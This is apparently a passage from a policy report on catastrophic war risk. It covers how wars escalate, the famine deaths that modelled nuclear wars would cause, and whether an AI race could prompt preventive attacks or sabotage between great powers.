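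Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a more alarming conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), from the university's Mershon Center, reports that he found no long-term decline in the deadliness of war or in the tendency of small wars to become large ones. He calculated that a conflict that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50 per cent chance of being as devastating to the combatants as the 1990 Iraq war, in which 20,000 to 35,000 fighters died. Such a conflict has a 2 per cent chance of matching the First World War and about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding every international war of the last two centuries.

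The 2 per cent figure matches the record, in which two of 95 wars were that large. If the 50 per cent figure refers to the number of deaths, it doesn't match, because only a quarter of the wars had more than 26,625 deaths. The Mershon Center also describes the odds in terms of a war's "intensity", so Braumoeller may have measured deaths relative to the size of the countries at war. Assuming 50 wars per century, he put the chance of a war that kills over 1 per cent of the world's population in battle at about 13 per cent in the next hundred years. Such a war would kill at least 70 million people in battle, several times the battle deaths of the Second World War.

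A critical review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects to Braumoeller's assumption that his power laws hold for wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data. Braumoeller had also compared wars before and after the Second World War, and could not show that the slopes of the two power laws differed. The reviewer complains that he then treated the distributions as identical in every other respect, without discussing several papers that find a break in war sizes around 1950. These objections do not prove that war has declined, but they are a good reason to use the power law only for wars up to about the size of the world wars.

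### How a war becomes large

A war can become large because it starts with heavy fighting, because it lasts a long time or because the fighting gets worse. Braumoeller favours the last explanation. Leaders do not like to lose, so they repeatedly decide to continue, and each decision may look reasonable and even reversible at the time.

Clauset and colleagues studied how the deadliness of wars changes from year to year, using yearly battle deaths from 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving states abroad between 1946 and 2008. They compared each year's deaths with the previous year's. In 44 per cent of cases the yearly figure stayed the same, partly because some figures are just a war's total divided by its length. In the other cases increases and decreases were about equally likely, and some were huge. Each further year of war carried about a 10 per cent risk that the fighting would become roughly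 twice as deadly, and a 1 per cent risk that it would become at least ten times as deadly. If those risks are independent from year to year, a five-year war has about a 4 per cent chance of at least one tenfold jump.

A simulation built each war from a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes in deaths. The simulated wars closely matched the historical record. Without the yearly changes, the simulation produced too few mid-sized civil wars and no interstate wars as large as the real ones. This supports the view that wars become large mainly by escalating.

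Civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths in a year tended to become less deadly the next year. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels run out of recruits and money sooner than governments do. They found no such tendency in large interstate wars, where governments can tax, conscript and bring in allies. This difference would explain why civil wars rarely reach the size of the largest interstate wars. It also suggests that a civil war becomes more dangerous when foreign governments supply the rebels, because outside help removes the limit on their recruits and money.

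The evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, compared with 1,415 from 188 civil wars. The simulation of interstate wars uses the yearly changes from civil wars. In the journal version, Clauset and colleagues call unchecked escalation only "a plausible mechanism" for Richardson's power law.

The simulated interstate wars matched the largest real ones best when the fighting could change twice a year instead of once. More chances to escalate before a war ends mean more very large wars. The paper is not about AI, but AI could have a similar effect if it shortened the time between a military move and the response. Yearly figures can't show whether this happens over days or hours, the timescale that matters most in a crisis between nuclear powers.

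### When great powers join

A war can also grow by drawing in more countries, which death counts do not measure directly. Research on AI and war has dealt almost entirely with great-power conflict, so Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars might be a comparably important source of catastrophic risk, by which they mean within a factor of ten of great-power war. They can't answer with a number because they do not estimate the risk of great-power war. But Model A, their formula for the direct route from a small war to a great-power war, is useful for sorting the evidence.

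The first factor is the rate of small wars. Uppsala University counted 65 active conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, the highest number since 1992, and eight were between states, up from two in 2023. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also gives 65 conflicts, spread over 35 countries. Many of these conflicts are years old, so the counts overstate how often new ones begin. According to research that Kempkey and colleagues cite, about 5 per cent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars, so a world average is a poor guide to the risk for any particular pair.

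Kempkey and colleagues illustrate the second factor, great powers joining on opposite sides, with Sudan and the South China Sea. At least six foreign states are supplying Sudan's civil war, and a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. They also say India and Pakistan have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time. That is doubtful, because in the two countries' 1971 war the Soviet Union backed India, while the United States and China leaned towards Pakistan.

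The third factor is pressure to escalate, which involvement can create. Soldiers or advisers from rival powers may run into each other by accident. A government may feel unable to abandon a public promise, or an ally may draw it into a fight. In a study by Paul Huth of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, the opponent escalated despite the promise in 41 per cent.

Nobody has measured the last factor, the failure rate of diplomacy, at all well, and the argument about the Cold War turns on it.

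### The Cold War objection

The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars between the 1940s and the 1980s, but none of these became a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own argument that proxy wars are a dangerous route to great-power war.

They reply that the outcome depends on pressure and on restraint together. A record of zero could mean that there was little pressure to escalate, or that there was a lot and governments managed it well. An example with invented numbers shows how little the zero can tell us:

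- Suppose there were 100 small wars, the superpowers took opposite sides in 40, and ten of these came under serious pressure to escalate. If diplomacy failed in 5 per cent of such cases, one would expect 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5 superpower wars. The chance of none at all would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.
- Suppose instead that only one of the 40 came under serious pressure, and that diplomacy had a 50 per cent chance of failing. One would again expect 0.5 superpower wars, and the chance of none would be 50 per cent.

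The first of these Cold Wars was full of danger that diplomats handled well, and the second was mostly calm with one very lucky escape. A record of zero is about equally likely in both, so telling them apart requires evidence about the crises themselves.

Kempkey and colleagues offer some examples. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, American forces went to DEFCON 3, a raised state of alert. At one American missile base, a rushed alert left a single crew physically able to launch missiles without authorization. American warning systems also produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The 1973 alert is the best example because it grew out of a regional war. The false alarms show that the Cold War was dangerous, but not that proxy wars caused the danger.

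The zero holds only for open war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Korea, American and Chinese troops fought each other for over two years, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as a near miss that ended in an armistice, but it was a small war that became a great-power war. One case in several dozen is a low rate, but it is not negligible over many decades of proxy wars.

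Another objection is that governments can use proxies to avoid a larger war. A government that arms local fighters can deny its role and pursue limited aims without sending its own army. Russia did this in the Donbas region of Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and the war escalated sharply when it gave up on proxies and invaded. Kempkey and colleagues accept that involvement and escalation may therefore move in opposite directions, so anyone who raises the second factor in Model A can't assume that the third stays the same.

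### Where AI enters

In their account, four things kept the Cold War's proxy wars from spreading. The superpowers had built up channels of communication over decades of crises. Leaders had hours to decide. Patrons were separate enough from the fighters they backed that a local attack did not automatically commit them to war. And each side knew roughly which acts might bring a nuclear response.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI could weaken several of these. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might mistake a great power's aircraft for a target. Shared AI surveillance could tie a patron more closely to the fighting, and fake messages or videos could make it harder for rivals to believe each other in a crisis. In the first invented Cold War above, raising the failure rate of diplomacy from 5 to 10 per cent would double the expected number of superpower wars to one and cut the chance of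 having none from 60 to 35 per cent. But AI might also lower the failure rate by improving early warning and communication. They judge an increase in risk "somewhat likely" and concede that the increase may be small. The argument is plausible, but it does not yet rest on any case in which AI drew a great power into a war.

They also describe an indirect route, Model B, in which no particular small war spreads. Here small wars make relations between great powers worse in general, and a crisis that begins elsewhere is then more likely to occur or to end badly:

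P(GPC | NGPC) = E_inst × R_crisis × R_c→g

The last two factors are the usual rate of crises between great powers and the chance that a crisis becomes a war. E_inst is a multiplier for the effect of small wars, and a value of 1 means no effect. To use invented numbers again, five crises per decade with a one-in-50 chance of war would give 0.1 wars per decade. If small wars raised E_inst to 1.2, the rate would be 0.12.

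AI matters more directly here because armies can test AI weapons in small wars and rivals can watch the results. Kempkey and colleagues say that battlefield lessons, joint drone production and shared supplies of parts from the war in Ukraine have drawn China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into closer military cooperation. A successful test could speed up an arms race, although a weapon that favours the defender might make attack less tempting. An assessor who uses both models must also avoid counting the same danger twice, because the war in Ukraine could both spread directly to other great powers and worsen relations between them.

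## How many people would a nuclear war kill?

No war has yet been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, so past wars don't show how many people one would kill. The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, which would be HSL-4 on CARMA's scale. Estimates for a modern nuclear war range from a few million deaths to more than five billion. In the highest estimates, most of the deaths would be from starvation, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit.

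### From fire to famine

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby through blast, heat and radiation. The heat also ignites flammable material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises over the city and draws in wind from all sides. The column can carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere is above the weather, so soot there can stay for years. It blocks sunlight, which cools the ground and shrinks harvests.

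The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence for each step. The Academies advise the US government on science, and Congress asked them for the study. They describe a formula, borrowed from research on wildfires, for the soot that a fire produces:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned

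The Hiroshima firestorm covered about 11.65 square kilometres and, by one estimate, the area held 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If all the fuel burned and each kilogram gave off 20 grams of soot, a common figure in studies of nuclear war, the fire produced about 9,000 tonnes.

Researchers have measured some of these quantities, though not in a modern city after a nuclear attack. American cities average 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, according to surveys of buildings, while Hamburg had roughly 150 or more before its firestorm in 1943. Burning forests give off about 0.5 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, and burning buildings about 7.7. Sunlight heated the smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those plumes contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest nuclear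 war whose effects scientists have modelled as far as famine would produce 250 times as much.

There is some historical evidence for the last steps too. Famines followed the eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815, whose sulphur particles cooled the climate. After Tambora, farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed. Scientists have to model the rest, including how fire spreads through rubble, how crops respond to sudden severe cold and whether governments would share food. The National Academies consider the uncertainty greatest at the two ends of the chain, the fires and the human response, and stress that it accumulates from one step to the next.

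### Six modelled wars

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They took six war scenarios, each lasting a week in May, and put the soot from each into a global climate model. They used the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the oceans to estimate fish catches. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once its stores had run out.

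| War | Soot, million tonnes | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Level by total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | HSL-5 |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | HSL-6 |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion | HSL-6 |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | HSL-6 |
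| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion | HSL-6 |
| United States–Russia, with allies and China | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | HSL-6 |

To count the people without food, the team assumed that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many residents as possible and nothing to the rest. They also assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Of the responses they tried without trade, this one causes the fewest deaths. The calculation uses the 2010 world population, about 6.7 billion.

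In the smallest case, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and harvests of the four crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years. Even that drop would be larger than any since records began in 1961. In the largest case, farmland cools by almost 15°C and harvests fall by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

Without the famine, every war in the table would be HSL-5. That includes the war between the United States and Russia, whose 360 million direct deaths are below the HSL-6 minimum of 500 million. (Adding the two columns of deaths counts some people twice, because the team did not subtract those killed in the war from those who need food. The overlap does not change any of the levels.)

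In the smallest war, the end of food trade causes more of the famine than the cold does. The team calculates that if food trade stopped while harvests stayed at 2010 levels, about 5 per cent of the world's people, or 350 million, would go without food. The total in the smallest war is lower only because people eat some of the grain that would otherwise feed livestock. With that grain, the world would have 13.5 per cent more food calories than in 2010, so nobody would have to starve if countries shared the food.

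People could avoid famine even in the 47-million-tonne case, but only if they ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. The team doubts that countries would manage this. Using food more carefully would make little difference in the largest war, where ending all household waste would reduce the number of people without food only from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion.

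The estimates could be too high because they leave out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, which could raise the death toll. The team used one climate model and one crop model, with a single simulation for each war producing more than 5 million tonnes of soot. The largest assumption is that trade stops completely, and better agreement between models would not remove it.

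### Can a regional nuclear war reach the top level?

On the team's assumptions, a war between India and Pakistan could easily kill more than 500 million people. Most of the hunger would be in other countries. In the 16-million-tonne case, the food supply falls by 41 per cent in China and 56 per cent in Russia. It barely changes in India and rises by about a fifth in Pakistan, if one ignores the destruction in both countries.

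The assumed size of the war is harder to defend. The National Academies cite estimates of 160 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads in 2024. Hitting cities with 250 weapons would take three-quarters of the two countries' combined arsenals, and they do not have 500. The larger cases also use weapons of 50 or 100 kilotons, whereas every weapon in the Academies' own regional scenario has a yield of 20 kilotons.

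That scenario has 150 warheads, about half of the two arsenals, since some weapons would be in reserve, under repair or already destroyed. Only 20 of them explode in or near cities. The other 130 hit targets elsewhere, on the theory that each side would try first to destroy the other's weapons. The Academies do not estimate the deaths, but the table allows a rough calculation:

- If all 150 warheads hit cities, a straight line between the first two rows of the table gives about 510 million deaths, just inside HSL-6.
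- If 20 warheads hit cities and each kills 270,000 people, the average in the smallest case, direct deaths there come to 5.4 million. That is near the bottom of HSL-5. Twenty such fires would produce about a million tonnes of soot, so any famine would depend mainly on whether governments stopped exporting food.

A regional nuclear war can therefore reach the top level, but probably only if both sides attack cities on a large scale. Wisakanto and colleagues mention only major nuclear powers at that level, so an assessor who relied on their wording would miss this possibility.

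A lower threshold would not entirely avoid the problem. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths within several years, across at least several regions of the world. Every war in the table kills far more than a million people, but the direct deaths in a war between India and Pakistan would be in one region. That war would therefore count as a global catastrophe under this definition, too, only if the famine spread.

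### How much soot would the fires produce?

Four of the five India–Pakistan cases use soot estimates that the atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and colleagues published in 2019. Toon's group estimates the fuel in a city from its population density, with a baseline of 11 tonnes per resident. (A later study of Washington found 3 to 38 tonnes per resident, depending on the district.) They assume that a firestorm burns all the fuel in the area first set alight, that a less intense fire burns half, and that each kilogram of fuel burned gives off 20 grams of soot.

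Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a much less alarming conclusion in 2018. They simulated how fire would spread after an explosion, applied the results to attacks on 100 cities in India and Pakistan, and found no severe global cooling. In their worst case, with no rubble to smother the flames, the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot.

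The National Academies point out that the Los Alamos team counted all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot. That means 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 50 times the 20 grams that Toon's group used. The team's soot total is therefore close to the 5 million tonnes in the smallest famine case, even though its fires burned only about 4 million tonnes of fuel. At 20 grams per kilogram, it would take 250 million tonnes of fuel to make 5 million tonnes of soot. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of a city would burn, but also about how high the smoke would rise.

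Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a thinly built American suburb, which contains far less fuel than the centre of a South Asian city. They also objected that the simulation ended too early for a firestorm to develop. The Los Alamos team defended its result. The large gap in fuel suggests that the first objection matters, but it does not show that the higher estimate is right.

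The National Academies find problems with both. They note that 20 grams of soot per kilogram is 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forests. They also doubt that every explosion would start a mass fire, which many climate studies assume. According to research from the 1960s, a firestorm needs at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, light winds, and half the buildings burning at once. Hiroshima met these conditions, but an average American city would not have enough fuel. The Academies know of no climate study that has applied these criteria.

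Smoke could still do harm without a firestorm, because sunlight might lift smoke from an ordinary spreading fire into the stratosphere, as it did with the forest smoke. The Academies calculate that the climate effect in the Los Alamos result would have been negligible with realistic soot figures.

If total deaths rise in a straight line between the first two rows of the table of wars, they pass 500 million, the threshold for HSL-6, at about 8 million tonnes of soot. Dividing the four estimates from Toon's group by 2.6, to match the measurements for buildings, gives 6, 10, 14 and 18 million tonnes. The first war would drop to HSL-5, and the other three would remain in HSL-6. Dividing by 40, to match forests, would leave all four below 1.2 million tonnes, too little soot for the resulting cold to raise any of them to HSL-6. The figure for buildings seems more suitable, since cities contain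 plastics and oil, which give off much more soot than wood.

The Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say which group is right. They also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside their remit. Their main recommendation is that several research teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Separately, the United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

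### A single tactical weapon

In the smallest scenario in the National Academies report, a government explodes one 20-kiloton weapon outside a city to show its resolve. No description in CARMA's table fits this, so an assessor would have to rate it by the number of deaths. Such a weapon might kill dozens to several thousand people if used against troops in open country (HSL-2 or HSL-3), and could kill 100,000 or more in a crowded city (HSL-4). One fire the size of Hiroshima's would have no noticeable effect on the world's climate, because its 9,000 tonnes of soot are comparable to what the Canadian and Australian forest fires sent into the stratosphere.

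HSL-3 is also the level of the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh. It fairly describes the immediate harm from what would be the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The larger danger is nuclear retaliation. Under the usual theory, the two sides escalate step by step until one of them prefers to stop, but nobody has tested this in a nuclear war. As with a naval clash between great powers, an assessor should enter the larger war that might follow as a separate scenario, here at HSL-5 or HSL-6.

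### What the uncertainty does to the top two levels

The boundary between the two severity levels, 500 million deaths, falls in the middle of the estimates for a regional nuclear war. Different targets, less soot or continued trade could each move the same war from one level to the other.

A war between the United States and Russia might not reach 500 million deaths either. The 2022 team assumed that 4,400 weapons would hit cities, but the National Academies' large-war scenario involves 2,000 warheads, of which 400 explode in or near cities. At the 2022 team's average of about 82,000 direct deaths per weapon, those 400 would kill about 33 million people. The true number could well be higher, since some of the weapons are larger and the biggest cities might be hit first, but without a famine the war would probably be HSL-5 by deaths. CARMA's wording would still put it in HSL-6. The wording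 therefore gives the more cautious classification for this war, while the death estimate does so for a war between India and Pakistan.

The dispute over soot affects the risk score less than it affects the estimated number of deaths. Suppose an assessor gives a war between India and Pakistan, with heavy attacks on cities, a 1 in 500 chance (an invented figure). If the war were certain to cause a famine that pushed total deaths above 500 million (HSL-6), it would score 8 on CARMA's matrix. If the chance of such a famine were only 1 in 10, the chance of an HSL-6 outcome would be 1 in 5,000, which also scores 8. The score would fall to 7 only if the assessor were more than 95 per cent sure that deaths would stay below 500 million, and the present evidence on how cities burn does not justify that much confidence.

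## Could AI give a great power a reason to attack first?

A government that fears a rival's AI could attack because it expects to be weaker later. Strategists call this a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that seems imminent. The debate about preventive war over AI relies heavily on a theory that treats war as failed bargaining. The theory tries to explain why two sides fight, even though fighting harms both, instead of agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

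### Why there is usually a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

For two states, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side as shares of what is at stake. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. A change in the balance of power shifts this range but does not remove it. Suppose $100 is at stake and war would cost each side $20. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the range of A's share that both sides prefer to war moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90, so the least B must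 give up to keep the peace rises from $30 to $50.

Fearon thinks rational governments miss such deals for two main reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own forces and an incentive to bluff. If both are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Telling the truth may not help. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have shown Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI cyberweapon would have the same problem, because revealing how the weapon worked would help the rival block it.

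The other reason, the commitment problem, matters more for preventive war. A rising state may sincerely promise to be generous later, but there is no world government to hold it to the promise once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not necessarily an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

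### When a shift in power removes the deal

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this failure. State 1 is rising and state 2 declining:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of everything at stake, now and in future. M₁ and M₂ are what each state could expect to get by fighting, and δ is a discount factor, slightly below 1 because people value later benefits less. The left side is how much the rising state's claim grows in one period. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows if the growth is larger than the saving, since the rising state can't credibly promise to take less than it could win by force.

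In this example with invented numbers, everything at stake is worth 100, and war would destroy 20 per cent of it. A benefit one year away counts for 5 per cent less than the same benefit today. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 32 to it (40 per cent of the remaining 80) and 48 to its opponent, and peace would save the other 20.

- **Slow shift.** The rising state's chance grows by one percentage point a year for 40 years, to 80 per cent. Fighting next year would be worth 32.8 to it, or about 31.2 in today's terms. The left side is −0.8, far below 20, and a deal remains possible in every later year too.
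- **Fast shift.** The chance jumps to 80 per cent next year. Fighting would then be worth 64, or 60.8 in today's terms. The left side is 28.8, which is more than 20, so the declining state attacks. It expects 48 from war now and at most 39.2 from waiting, even if its rival concedes everything for the first year.

Both cases end with the same balance of power. With these numbers and equal yearly steps, attacking would be worthwhile only if the full 40-point shift took about four years or less.

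For patient states, which value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for a single lasting shift in power becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. Since Δ can't exceed 1, the condition can't hold if war would destroy half or more. In this model, a government therefore has a preventive reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it expects the fighting to stay limited.

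Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift. If deterring an attack year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat, a state may choose to fight. An AI arms race that neither side could safely leave might have this effect, although each side would again have to weigh the damage a nuclear war would cause.

The historical evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large, rapid economic shifts between states are exceedingly rare. To create a motive for preventive war, AI would have to change the balance of power much faster than ordinary economic growth does.

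### What would have to be true of an AI race

The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A preventive attack makes sense only if a government believes that it can see its rival pulling ahead, that the lead will be decisive, that it cannot catch up later, and that force can stop the rival without unacceptable harm to itself.

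A lead in AI is hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method inside it. A government may also misjudge how close its rival is. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unclear size and timing.

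The main disagreement is over whether the lead would be decisive. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages are easy to overstate, because opponents adapt and even a perfect intelligence would face the usual obstacles to a quick victory over a great power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so even a state with a massive economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear peer. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

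Nuclear weapons would therefore limit how far power could shift. If they kept the rising state's chance of winning in the fast example to 60 per cent instead of 80, the left side of Powell's condition would fall from 28.8 to 13.6, and the deal would hold. But coercion in smaller disputes would still be possible, and in Fearon's own theory, that is what a declining state worries about. Beliefs also matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could motivate a preventive strike even if such an attack is not technically feasible.

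How long a lead lasts depends largely on how AI spreads. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a RAND report on preventive attack. If armies and companies adopt AI slowly, a government that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. It would have less time if AI rapidly improved itself and then quickly changed the military balance.

An attack would also have to work to be worth launching. A strike on a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but the rival may have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers still know how to build another. Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. If a strike delays the rival by only a year, the attacker suffers the losses of war and then faces the same problem again. RAND's researchers, quoted by Clark, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to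 make such a strike less attractive.

If a government had a 50% chance of holding each of the four beliefs, given that it held the earlier ones, the chance of it holding all four would be 1 in 16. The true odds could be higher because the beliefs support each other. A leader who thinks that AGI will transform warfare is also likely to think that a country that comes second can never catch up.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The state without AGI has more to fear, but it has to act on a forecast, while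 a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better means of attack.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue the opposite, that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), mainly because of the commitment problem. Both sides accept that a large and rapid shift in power could cause war. They disagree about whether AI will produce such a shift and whether leaders will expect it in time to act, and bargaining theory can't settle either question.

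### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Miles Brundage argues instead that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security, which could cause accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

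Fearon's two reasons for war help explain why this is hard to resolve. A shorter period of uncertainty would reduce the private-information problem, but a faster change in power would worsen the commitment problem. Kreps's proposal would be safest if governments learned quickly what AGI could do but its military effects arrived slowly. A secret race followed by a sudden advantage would create both problems.

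RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the decision to race by comparing the United States and China to two prisoners who can't coordinate. Suppose each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each country then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

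*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of such games to include risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose each country that races adds a danger worth −1.5 to both. Racing alone now gives 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. If the other country races, joining in gives −1 and holding back gives −0.5. Each country now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. This result depends on both governments taking the shared danger seriously, and the games do not measure whether they do. The games also do not show that a government losing the race would attack.

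### Six routes to war

Preventive war is one of six routes that Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examine in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), which RAND summarises. AI could also:

- give a state a military or economic advantage that tempts it into aggression
- make war cheaper in lives and money
- cause unrest that leaders try to deflect by attacking another country
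- start or worsen a crisis through an accident or loss of control
- give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt that an advantage alone would cause a war, because the weaker side can offer more. A fall in the cost of fighting is more worrying. In the $100 example, cutting that cost from $20 to $5 for each side would narrow the range of splits both would accept from $30–$70 to $45–$55. A deal would still exist, but a small misjudgement could lead both sides to miss it.

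The four researchers think that none of the six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would turn a peaceful relationship into a war, but they are weaker in a crisis already under way, particularly if AI has left less time for oversight.

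An unlikely war can still have a high risk score. A 1-in-500 chance of a great-power war at HSL-5 would score 7 out of 9 on CARMA's matrix, so a reader can accept RAND's conclusion and still treat AI-linked war as a serious risk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a way to manage the AI race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

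The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that great powers are already in roughly this position. The threat of sabotage gives states less reason to race for dominance, and they have less reason to start a larger war if they can sabotage a rival instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine this threat with limits on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and with efforts to stay competitive.

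In Powell's terms, successful sabotage would keep the rival's power from rising suddenly. But an attack that destroys little is also easier to justify. If patient states could settle the matter with an attack that destroyed only 2 per cent of what was at stake, an expected rise of just over two percentage points in the rival's chance of winning would be enough to prompt one. The proposal works best if states hold back because they fear sabotage, so that it seldom has to be carried out.

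Detection is a serious problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour transparency, including inspections, and the largest training runs need facilities that are hard to hide. Later steps could be much less visible, especially if a laboratory found a way to train powerful systems with fewer chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Such markings could reveal a declared weapon, but probably not a civilian model that had become powerful enough to design one.

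States would also have to agree on a red line, the point at which a project becomes a bid for dominance. Such a point is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because AI improves through many small steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to clarify in advance how they would escalate, so that sabotage does not look like the start of a general war. That could make the response more predictable, but states would still have to decide which training run should provoke it. A government might even prefer to keep its red line vague, or to exaggerate how low it is, to slow its rival.

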